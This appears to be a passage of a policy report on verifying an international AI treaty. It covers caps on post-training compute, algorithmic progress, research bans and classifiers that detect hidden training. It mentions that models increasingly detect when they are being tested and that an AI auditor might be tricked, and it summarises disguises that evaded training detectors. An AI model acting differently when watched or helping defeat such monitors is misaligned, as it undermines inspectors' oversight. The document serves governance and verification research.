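Estimates of the computation used in this reinforcement learning run differ by a factor of about five. Khatri and colleagues give 100,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or 3.75% of the pre-training computation, while Epoch AI gives one-fifth. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so one-fifth would be 6 × 10²³. But an H800 is no faster than an H100 at half precision, so 100,000 hours would supply at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, even at full speed. Reinforcement learning also runs far below full speed, because much of the work is inference.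 At 20% of full speed, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume in their main calculation, the run would have used about 7 × 10²² FLOP. The lower estimate is therefore more credible.

Developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning. OpenAI used over ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and xAI reportedly used about as much for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts Grok 4's post-training at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP and thinks it brought little improvement, though he calls this evidence inconclusive.

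Khatri and colleagues measured how returns flatten. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on experiments, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems, and fitted the results to this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computation used for reinforcement learning, R is the share of test problems the model solves, and R₀ is the share it solved before training. A is the ceiling, M is the computation that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, a developer gets 50% of the possible gain by using M, 75% by using three times as much, and 90% by using nine times as much. When the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

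The ceiling depends partly on the training recipe. With the best recipe, the 8-billion-weight model would level off at 61% of the problems. In an earlier comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger base model also reached a higher ceiling. Even if states held the base model and the amount of computation fixed, progress could continue if researchers kept improving the recipe.

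Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. They test this by giving the model many attempts at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves with one attempt, and pass@64 is the share it solves at least once in 64. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier findings that base models can already backtrack and check their own work.

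Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects. They trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave them up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. In mathematics, the trained models usually did better on the first attempt but worse over 1,024 attempts. On a puzzle task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

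They also compared the Qwen model's strategies on 240 questions before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may not have been new, since the original might have found them with more attempts. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that training could produce the BoxNet result by making rare but valid strategies more common, without teaching the model any new ones.

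Ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reward when a model never solves a problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that developers can overcome this by adding outside structure to the training, so that the model starts to solve such problems.

### What more inference does to a limit on training

Ord argues that more inference can partly replace more training. He cites an Epoch estimate that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training, though the gains often level off after inference has grown by a factor of a few hundred or a few thousand. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*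 that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually cuts the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. Current public models already reason at length, so their scores reflect some of that saving.

If progress shifts towards inference, Ord expects weights to matter somewhat less and chips to matter more. A model that needs 100 times more inference per task can do only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. Someone who steals or downloads it still has to pay for the inference, so free weights save less money. Under a run cap, a state with many chips would get much more from a public model than a state with few, which would favour the United States.

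Misuse is an exception, because an attacker may need only a few successes. AISI estimates that one network attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46. At 1,000 times that, an attack would cost $46,000, which could be worthwhile for one valuable target but not for thousands of ordinary ones.

Ord also notes that companies can spread inference across many smaller data centres, which makes it harder for governments to follow progress by watching the largest sites. He suggests that regulators could keep a high threshold for pre-training and add a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use large amounts of inference. They could also test models with a large inference budget. He wants to keep training thresholds because models with more training benefit from extra inference too.

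Developers can also train a model on the results of extra inference. DeepMind improved its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, and DeepMind then trained it to choose similar moves without the search. The improved program played even better when it searched again, and DeepMind repeated the process. After 40 days, the program's rating was 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Without any search, it still played at a professional level. Ord thinks the same process could speed up progress in language models, but he had seen no laboratory succeed with it by October 2025.

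### The MIRI draft's cap on further training

Scher and colleagues think states can prevent large modifications of public models even though they cannot stop people from using them. Their draft therefore treats any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, subject to the separate cap of 10²³ FLOP, about 2.5% of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. The definition of a training run includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, repeated self-play and large searches for the best training settings, but not scaffolding or ordinary inference.

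Classifying all such training as post-training prevents a developer from resuming an old model's pre-training under the higher limit for new runs. Runs large enough to need inspectors' approval can also use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could leave distillation off that list or allow it only with certain teacher models.

The cap would rule out projects as large as Composer 2. It would probably have allowed the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, though that run, at 7 × 10²² FLOP, would have needed approval. Recent public models have already had extensive reinforcement learning, so a run of the same size today would probably improve them much less.

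Smaller experiments would need no approval. Cheng and colleagues generated about 1.6 million attempts of up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) for each model. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and generating the token takes another two. Their reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-14B therefore used at most about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the level that a state would have to report. Even a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could reach the cap.

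### What should count towards the cap

Article IV of the MIRI draft limits each post-training run but gives no rule for adding up successive runs. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose instead counting everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models and discarded attempts. They would leave out open models and data that the developer gets free from others, because anyone can already use these and records of what went into them are often poor.

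Suppose a company downloads Kimi K2.5 and makes four trial runs of 2 × 10²² FLOP each. It discards the results, then uses a run of 6 × 10²² FLOP to train the model it will release. The table applies four counting rules to that model, each with a cap of 10²³ FLOP.

| What counts | FLOP counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately (MIRI draft) | 6 × 10²² | Allowed |
| All the company's runs, without the base model (Casper and colleagues) | 1.4 × 10²³ | Banned |
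| Final run plus the base model (Keep the Future Human) | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training only if it exceeds 15% of the base model's computation (Pistillo and Villalobos) | 0 | Allowed |

The MIRI draft and Casper's rule lead to opposite results for the same weights. Even the result under the draft is open to dispute, because inspectors might decide that the four trials were a search for the best settings and count them and the final training as one run.

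Pistillo and Villalobos proposed their 15% rule for an American reporting requirement with a much higher threshold. They based it on older models, in which fine-tuning reliably improved general performance only once it reached about 14% of the original computation. DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved greatly with only 3.75%, so the rule would now miss some of the most important training.

Counting the base model's training compute would be too strict, because it would ban even small fine-tuning runs on most leading public models. Casper and colleagues do not say how regulators should treat further training of an open model that is already over a threshold. They point to a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have set a separate limit of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning large models. The MIRI draft also sets a separate limit, which is 300 times lower.

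A treaty needs to count successive runs together. Otherwise a company could train a public model with 9 × 10²² FLOP ten times in a row, and each run would be lawful although the total was nine times the cap. Casper and colleagues would close part of this gap by counting what the same developer, including its formal partners, had released in the previous six months, but the count could restart from zero when another company downloaded the result. Attaching the count to the weights would be safer for a treaty. Each existing model would start at zero when the agreement took effect, and every later run on it would add to its total, whoever carried it out. Developers would have to publish a training record with each new version, though small unreported runs would still be missing from the record.

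Teacher models are harder to count, since including all of a teacher's training compute would likewise ban almost any distillation from a leading model. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest assuming that reusing a model saves a developer up to a factor of ten in compute, so a student run of 2 × 10²² FLOP might count as 2 × 10²³ and exceed the cap. But a public teacher mostly passes on abilities that anyone can already download, whereas a closed teacher such as Mythos 5.2 could bring public models closer to the frontier even if nobody trained a larger model. States should therefore restrict distillation from closed models directly and, for public teachers, count only the compute used to generate their outputs.

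Whether discarded runs count toward the cap makes a large difference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving them out, which Casper and colleagues regard as a loophole. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's over roughly the following year. If developers under the cap divided their computation the same way, counting everything would limit a final run to between 1 × 10²² and 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. The real effect would be smaller, because the percentages measure spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

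Counting discarded runs would still be the better rule, since inspectors would not have to decide which failed runs had taught the developer something. States could raise the cap to allow for discarded runs. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risk, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. They would also set a separate limit on cost, because a developer could pay experts to write training examples, which uses no computation.

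### Whether the base model sets a ceiling

If developers can keep improving a downloaded model, a cap on new runs might do little to stop progress. Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, gives some support for this worry. Cursor says it built this model on Kimi K2.5 as well, with 85% of the computation going into additional training and reinforcement learning. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5 as a rival to GPT-5.5 at coding. Kimi K2.5 was about level with GPT-5 on Epoch's general index, so further training may have closed the gap in coding between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

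But on Cursor's figures, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 330 times the MIRI draft's cap, and code is unusually easy to grade automatically. Cursor is also training a much larger base for its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation, and expects "a major leap in model capability". A company that could get the same improvement from Kimi K2.5 would have little reason to pay for a new base.

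Further training could still make a model more dangerous even if the base model set a ceiling on its abilities. Suppose a model attempts AISI's 32-step network attack, has the same chance of success at each step and cannot recover from a mistake. Raising its success rate per step from 90% to 98% would raise its chance of completing the attack from about 3% to about 52%. Reinforcement learning could produce that change just by making the model more reliable.

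Reliability matters less when an attacker can easily check results and try again. Someone looking for a working exploit could run the original model hundreds of times and keep the one success, so limiting further training would give little protection. In biology, each failed attempt could take months of laboratory work, so a more reliable model would be much more dangerous than one that was occasionally right.

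Current evidence suggests that a downloaded model's capabilities have a ceiling, which developers can raise somewhat, at increasing cost, unless they find better methods. Scher and colleagues worry particularly about inventions that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference, because states might get little warning of them. The pass@k experiments can't settle the matter because they used models with 12 or 14 billion weights and mostly short problems, while frontier models are far larger and increasingly work for hours on one task.

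A government testing body could run a more useful experiment. It would give several teams the same recent public model, with 10²³ FLOP each for further training, and allow some of them to continue to 10²⁴. It would compare their models with the original on long, unpublished tasks, using the same tools and up to 1,000 attempts at each task. If the original eventually solved nearly everything the trained models did, and the extra computation added little, the base model would be limiting what further training could achieve, and a cap on new runs would retain most of its value. If the trained models solved many tasks that the original never did, and kept improving up to 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit on each run would not be enough and states would need a cumulative cap.

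## Whether states can promise to stop research on training methods

A cap in FLOP weakens as training methods improve, so the MIRI draft would have states stop some research as well as large training runs. Other states would find the promise on research much harder to check, because a few people with a small cluster of chips can start work on a better method.

### How fast better methods weaken a cap

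Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. The MIRI draft relies on a rate of a factor of 3 a year, which comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which collects the published estimates, gives that figure a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64.

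Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. According to Epoch AI, the paper's main method gives a factor of 6 a year, with a range from 2 to 50 across families of models. Two alternative methods give 10 and 20.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, found even faster rates in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he measured how fast the training computation needed to reach it fell, using only models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The median was a 16-fold drop per year. When he gave more weight to the scores he considered more informative, the average was about 60-fold. He expected a drop of about 20-fold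 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

The table applies these rates to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The middle column gives the size of the run a developer would have needed, on the day the cap took effect, to match a lawful run three years later. The last column gives the cap that would keep lawful models no better than at the start.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Run that 10²⁴ FLOP matches after three years | Cap that holds capability constant |
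|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| Factor of 6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| Factor of 16 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Factor of 60 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

At a factor of 3, a lawful run would match one about two-fifths the size of GPT-5's estimated training run. At a factor of 6, it would match one more than three times the size of GPT-5's. States could respond by lowering the cap, but at a factor of 6 the new cap would have to be so low that 16 unmonitored H100s could reach it in less than four days at full speed.

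The highest measured rates of progress probably overstate the danger. Some of that progress comes from distillation, which looks more efficient than it is because researchers usually don't count the teacher model's computation. Distillation can help a small run match an existing model, but Epoch AI notes that it doesn't give access to higher capabilities. If a halt prevented stronger teacher models, distillation would stop adding progress once small models had caught up with the best existing ones.

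The data are also thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Compounded over a year, that gain would be an improvement of more than 200 million times. The Epoch AI post treats such results as obvious outliers and offers a guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. A negotiator can't rely on any single rate, but should assume that a cap left unchanged for three years would lose most of its effect.

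### What states would forbid

The MIRI draft restricts research on better training methods, as well as research on how to spread a training run across many small sites, design more efficient AI chips and improve their manufacture. A division of the technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which states could not conduct, fund, host, teach or publish. Each state would also need an agency to advise researchers in neighbouring fields, penalise violations and take reports from anyone who made a banned discovery by accident.

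The technical body would keep a list of approved techniques for training runs above 10²² FLOP. Suppose a hospital group wants to train a diagnostic model with 5 × 10²² FLOP. It gives inspectors its code, which uses the Transformer design (2017), AdamW (2018), a rule for adjusting the model's weights, and FlashAttention (2022), a faster way of doing one of the Transformer's calculations. If all three are on the list, the inspectors can approve the run. If the group's engineers have invented a replacement for AdamW that halves the computation, they can't use it unless the technical body adds it to the list. The body would have good reason to refuse, since the invention would also help anyone training a general-purpose model.

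The example also shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Scher and colleagues exempt narrow applications, but a method invented for one application may work just as well for others. Researchers also often can't tell whether an idea will bring large enough gains to fall under the ban until they have tested it.

Training data make the boundary of a research ban even harder to draw. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in training data. Data collections in GPT-2's era relied on pages that Reddit users had linked to, while newer ones draw on the whole internet and use a trained classifier to select the most useful text. Better data mattered more than better designs in their small-scale tests, but they call it naive to conclude that data produced most of the progress. If data matter even half as much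 as designs, a research ban would have to cover companies that collect, filter and write training material, many of which also do ordinary work for banks and hospitals.

Safety research raises a similar problem. Scher and colleagues would lift the halt only after researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems. To do that work, researchers need to train models and try new methods on them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, developed partly to make models follow people's wishes, also made the models far more useful. A ban on every such method would delay the research needed to lift the halt.

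### How much computation researchers need

If useful research required thousands of chips, inspectors could control it by watching data centres. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests that premise by tracing 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it adds up the computation used for the paper that introduced it and estimates the speed of the hardware. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The MIRI draft, which Barnett co-wrote, lets anyone run a cluster of 16 H100s without declaring it.

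The experiments in "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, which a single H100 at full speed could do in about 11 hours. Other innovations need many chips but little computation. Developing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among chips, took hardware equal to about 50 H100s but a negligible number of operations.

Barnett counted only published experiments and left out failed ones, so the projects used more computation than he reports. But researchers with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. The computation used to develop innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if that continued, half of the innovations published in 2028 would take more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. It is unclear how much of this growth was necessary and how much occurred because more chips were available.

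*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging for a negotiator. The team removed modern improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10, while the 2024 study had estimated a total reduction by a factor of 22,000 over 11 years.

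Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an earlier design for language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the level of notable models in 2023, they estimate that an early version of the Transformer had a 352-fold advantage. Better balance between model size and the amount of training data adds another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain. They conclude that limits on computation may substantially slow the search for better methods, since researchers who can't run large tests may not recognise the most valuable ideas.

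These results are compatible with Barnett's. He counts every innovation equally, however much it contributed, and an idea first tested on a few chips may show its full value only on thousands, as the Transformer did. A secret team could therefore invent methods with little equipment, but to learn which ones work at the frontier, it would need to run tests that inspectors are more likely to notice.

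This argument rests on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights. The training run size at which the Transformer's advantage becomes very large, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, is also only slightly above the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the main finding but suggests another explanation, that researchers developed methods that favour large runs because companies kept building larger data centres. Under a cap, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well in small runs, but nobody knows how many exist.

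### Watching laboratories that declare themselves

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban but does not say exactly which research the ban should cover. Twelve of them apply to declared organisations, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which could keep running their existing models but would have to stop improving them.

Under one proposal, an AI system would read all of a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to foreign inspectors. The inspectors would learn little about the laboratory's trade secrets, but they would need to know that the laboratory had submitted all of its code and that nobody could trick the AI system into approving a forbidden experiment.

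States could also station auditors permanently in each laboratory. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI auditor would have a harder job, because instruments show what a reactor is doing but researchers can discuss a new training method over lunch. Scher suggests installing monitoring software on work devices and, in the strictest version, having researchers work in secure rooms without their phones.

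Laboratories could also register their research plans before starting work, much as drug companies register clinical trials. Registration would mostly prevent accidental violations. A laboratory caught running an unregistered experiment could also hardly use the common excuse that it had misunderstood the rules.

The most useful check may be on training runs in monitored data centres. Inspectors would review the code for each run and reject any method that was not already known, unless it had no bearing on frontier AI. A secret team that discovered a better method could not use it on the largest declared clusters, though it could still use chips it had hidden. This rule would be easier to verify than a promise to stop research, because inspectors can read the code on known machines but can't see researchers' ideas.

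Inspectors could also test finished models for capabilities that the declared computation and methods do not explain. A surprisingly good result would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because researchers can't yet accurately predict what a training run will produce. Models can also increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

Scher expects a legal ban to reduce total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. He calls this estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe states will enforce the ban. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, training efficiency that had been growing by a factor of 3 a year would grow by a factor of about 1.12. After three years, a training run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then match one that originally needed 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 2.7 × 10²⁵ without the ban.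 The ban would therefore have a large benefit even without stopping all research. However, progress might slow by less than this if the remaining researchers were the most capable ones and worked for a government.

### Why states might doubt each other's promises

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could follow the careers of so few people and ask why several had left public view at once. But a government would need to recruit only a few dozen of them for a secret project. To make such offers less tempting, states could pay researchers to do permitted work. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed on peaceful projects.

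Some governments might be unable to enforce a ban at home. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated the right to free speech. An American ban on publishing training methods could face the same challenge, and other states would not know in advance how the courts would rule. In countries with weaker courts, governments are likely to face too few limits on how they enforce a ban. Scher warns that governments given the powers needed to monitor researchers could use them for political repression.

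States also can't withdraw methods that are already public. Barnett could trace the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because Meta and DeepSeek had described their training in detail. A research ban would affect only later discoveries. It would also make foreign research harder to follow, because restricted work would no longer appear in journals.

A promise to stop research will be hardest to believe once AI systems can do most of that research themselves. Scher thinks they may do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. He suggests that states could limit code to 5% of a new model's training data and reject models that score too well on tests of AI research. Neither rule would affect models that people have already downloaded. Inspectors could screen what models do in monitored data centres, which would raise fewer legal objections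 than monitoring people, but they could not screen a public model running on a small undeclared cluster.

### What happened to the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for a ban on work that fairly small teams can do in ordinary-looking laboratories. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. They may still study dangerous organisms to make vaccines or prepare defences, so whether research violates the convention often depends on what the researchers intend. The convention provided no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

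The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then broke it. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes that hid a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

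Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat, later said he had believed the United States was secretly developing such weapons too. Without inspections, Soviet officials had little evidence to correct that belief. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. Companies and intelligence agencies would probably raise both objections to inspections of AI research.

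An AI agreement with resident auditors and code review would be much stronger than the original convention. But the Soviet case shows that a determined government can conceal a very large programme for more than 15 years, and a secret AI research team could be far smaller.

The main reply is that a state needs a great deal of computation to turn a better training method into a frontier model. By contrast, it can grow anthrax in equipment much like that of a vaccine factory. A secret discovery about training is therefore of limited use as long as inspectors watch the large data centres.

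The reply weakens the longer the secret research continues. Suppose, pessimistically, that a team working alone matches the historical rate of progress, cutting the compute needed for training by a factor of 3 a year for three years. A model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would then take 3.7 × 10²⁴. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could train it in about 108 days instead of eight years. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a site of that size.

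A broken research promise is most dangerous when the state that breaks it has also kept its chips. Without hiding any of them, it could do the research secretly, keep its large data centres under inspection, and use the new method only after leaving the agreement. With 100,000 H100s, the same run would take about 26 hours instead of 29 days, and other states would lose nearly all of the warning time that a run cap and cluster limit were supposed to give them.

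Negotiators should expect a research ban to slow progress but should not count on it to stop progress. They can enforce the approved list in monitored data centres, where a violation leaves evidence in the code. They should also review the run cap every year, using tests of the best lawful models, since some research will continue whatever states have promised. If experiments on much larger models confirmed that the most valuable methods show their value only at scale, states could restrict only the larger tests and leave small university experiments alone. That would restrict researchers much less, and states could verify compliance by monitoring chips.

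## Telling prohibited training from permitted fine-tuning and inference

Chips that run a hospital's chatbot can also be used to train a prohibited model, so inspectors have to find out what chips are doing as well as where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether the operator did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether undeclared data centres exist. A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever question inspectors were least able to answer, so thorough checks on three of them would do little to prevent cheating if inspectors neglected the fourth.

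Their framework covers workloads that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40% of full speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times the MIRI draft's limit on new runs and 40 times its cap on further training of older models. Methods that would catch a frontier training run may therefore miss smaller violations of the MIRI draft.

### Counting the chips

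Inspectors could count chips at declared sites as soon as states let them in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe visits in which inspectors also install security cameras to make sure that no chips leave. The operator would reveal the site's size and layout but nothing about its models.

Servers in known places could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 km of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. If the owner extracted that key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart expect that chips would need better tamper protection before states could rely on this method.

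### What training looks like from outside

In each training step, a model processes a batch of data, then the software works backwards through the calculation to find how each weight contributed to the errors and updates the weights. Inference needs only the first part, the forward calculation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward calculation takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

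Large training runs also produce a regular pattern in network traffic and power use. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange and combine their results before the next step. During each exchange, traffic between the chips rises and their power use falls, so the whole site's power draw goes up and down about once a second. Inference is less regular because separate copies of a model can serve different customers without waiting for each other. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which cloud operators could safely add about 21% more servers to a power supply used for inference, but only about 3% more to one used for training, because the training peaks coincided.

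Duration and memory use can also help distinguish training from inference. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training typically keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, while inference load varies unpredictably. Training software must also keep intermediate results in memory for the backward calculation, and one of Rahman and Tajdari's signals is memory use that rises and then levels off.

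Small fine-tuning runs produce much the same pattern on fewer chips. Suppose a company fine-tunes a downloaded model on 64 H100s at 40% of full speed. Under the MIRI draft, a three-day job stays below 10²² FLOP and needs no approval, while a ten-week job exceeds the cap of 10²³ FLOP. A five-minute recording would look the same in both cases, so inspectors would also need to know how many chips ran the job and for how long.

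Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because the model spends most of its training time generating attempts, which is inference. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long, and over 95% with answers of 32,000 tokens or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports a lower share, 70% of computing resources at 16,000 tokens. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers generate these attempts with the same software that serves customers.

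Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if a developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for only about a quarter of the operations. Generation still takes much longer than training because the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A power meter could therefore show what looks like inference nine-tenths of the time, even though three-quarters of the computation that a treaty would count took place in the remaining tenth.

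Reinforcement learning still differs from ordinary inference in ways that inspectors could look for. In each round, some chips finish their attempts early and sit idle until the longest attempt ends, and then the software updates the weights. These updates are the most direct evidence, since inference doesn't change the weights. With secure access to the chips' memory and a reliable fingerprint of every permitted model, inspectors could check that the weights still matched a permitted model, even if the work looked like inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that without such access, the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

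### How well classifiers have worked

Four experiments published in 2026 tested whether software can recognise training from physical signals. Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, and their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

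They then spent five rounds designing disguises for training and improving the classifier to catch them. The classifier usually did well when tested on new kinds of disguise, and it caught at least 99.6% of training that used several chips together. The hardest disguises, designed with knowledge of how an earlier version of the classifier worked, reduced detection to between 43% and 87%. The operator could also falsify the readings, since its own software reports them, so inspectors would need chips that protect the readings from tampering.

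Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. An inspector could own such a sensor and keep it out of the operator's control. Using five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates with a lot of inference, 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief fall in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

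*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tried a different approach on the same kind of chip. The software learned only what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else, so nobody had to guess how a cheat might disguise training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

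This approach depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. In Kimpson's tests, a small amount of training mixed into the recording could stop the monitor from detecting training, without causing false alarms that would warn the inspectors. Inspectors would therefore have to control what the chips did during the recording. The tests also used a model with only 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of current public models.

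Sensors on individual chips would be expensive to install across a large site. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, considered a single meter on the power supply to a whole data centre. They used simulated data, because companies keep real measurements secret. Their method looks for the once-a-second rhythm of a large run, even if the rhythm drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training in five-minute recordings and gave false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run.

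The strongest disguise found escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of simulated runs, but in a small experiment it nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model equally well. A battery between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the rhythm of the chips' power use, and a data centre might install one to help the electricity grid. Inspectors would then have to place their meter between the battery and the chips. The method also detects permitted fine-tuning and some kinds of batch inference, because they can have a similar rhythm.

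None of the four experiments lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. That is a serious gap for a treaty that tries to limit further training of downloaded models.

### How false alarms add up

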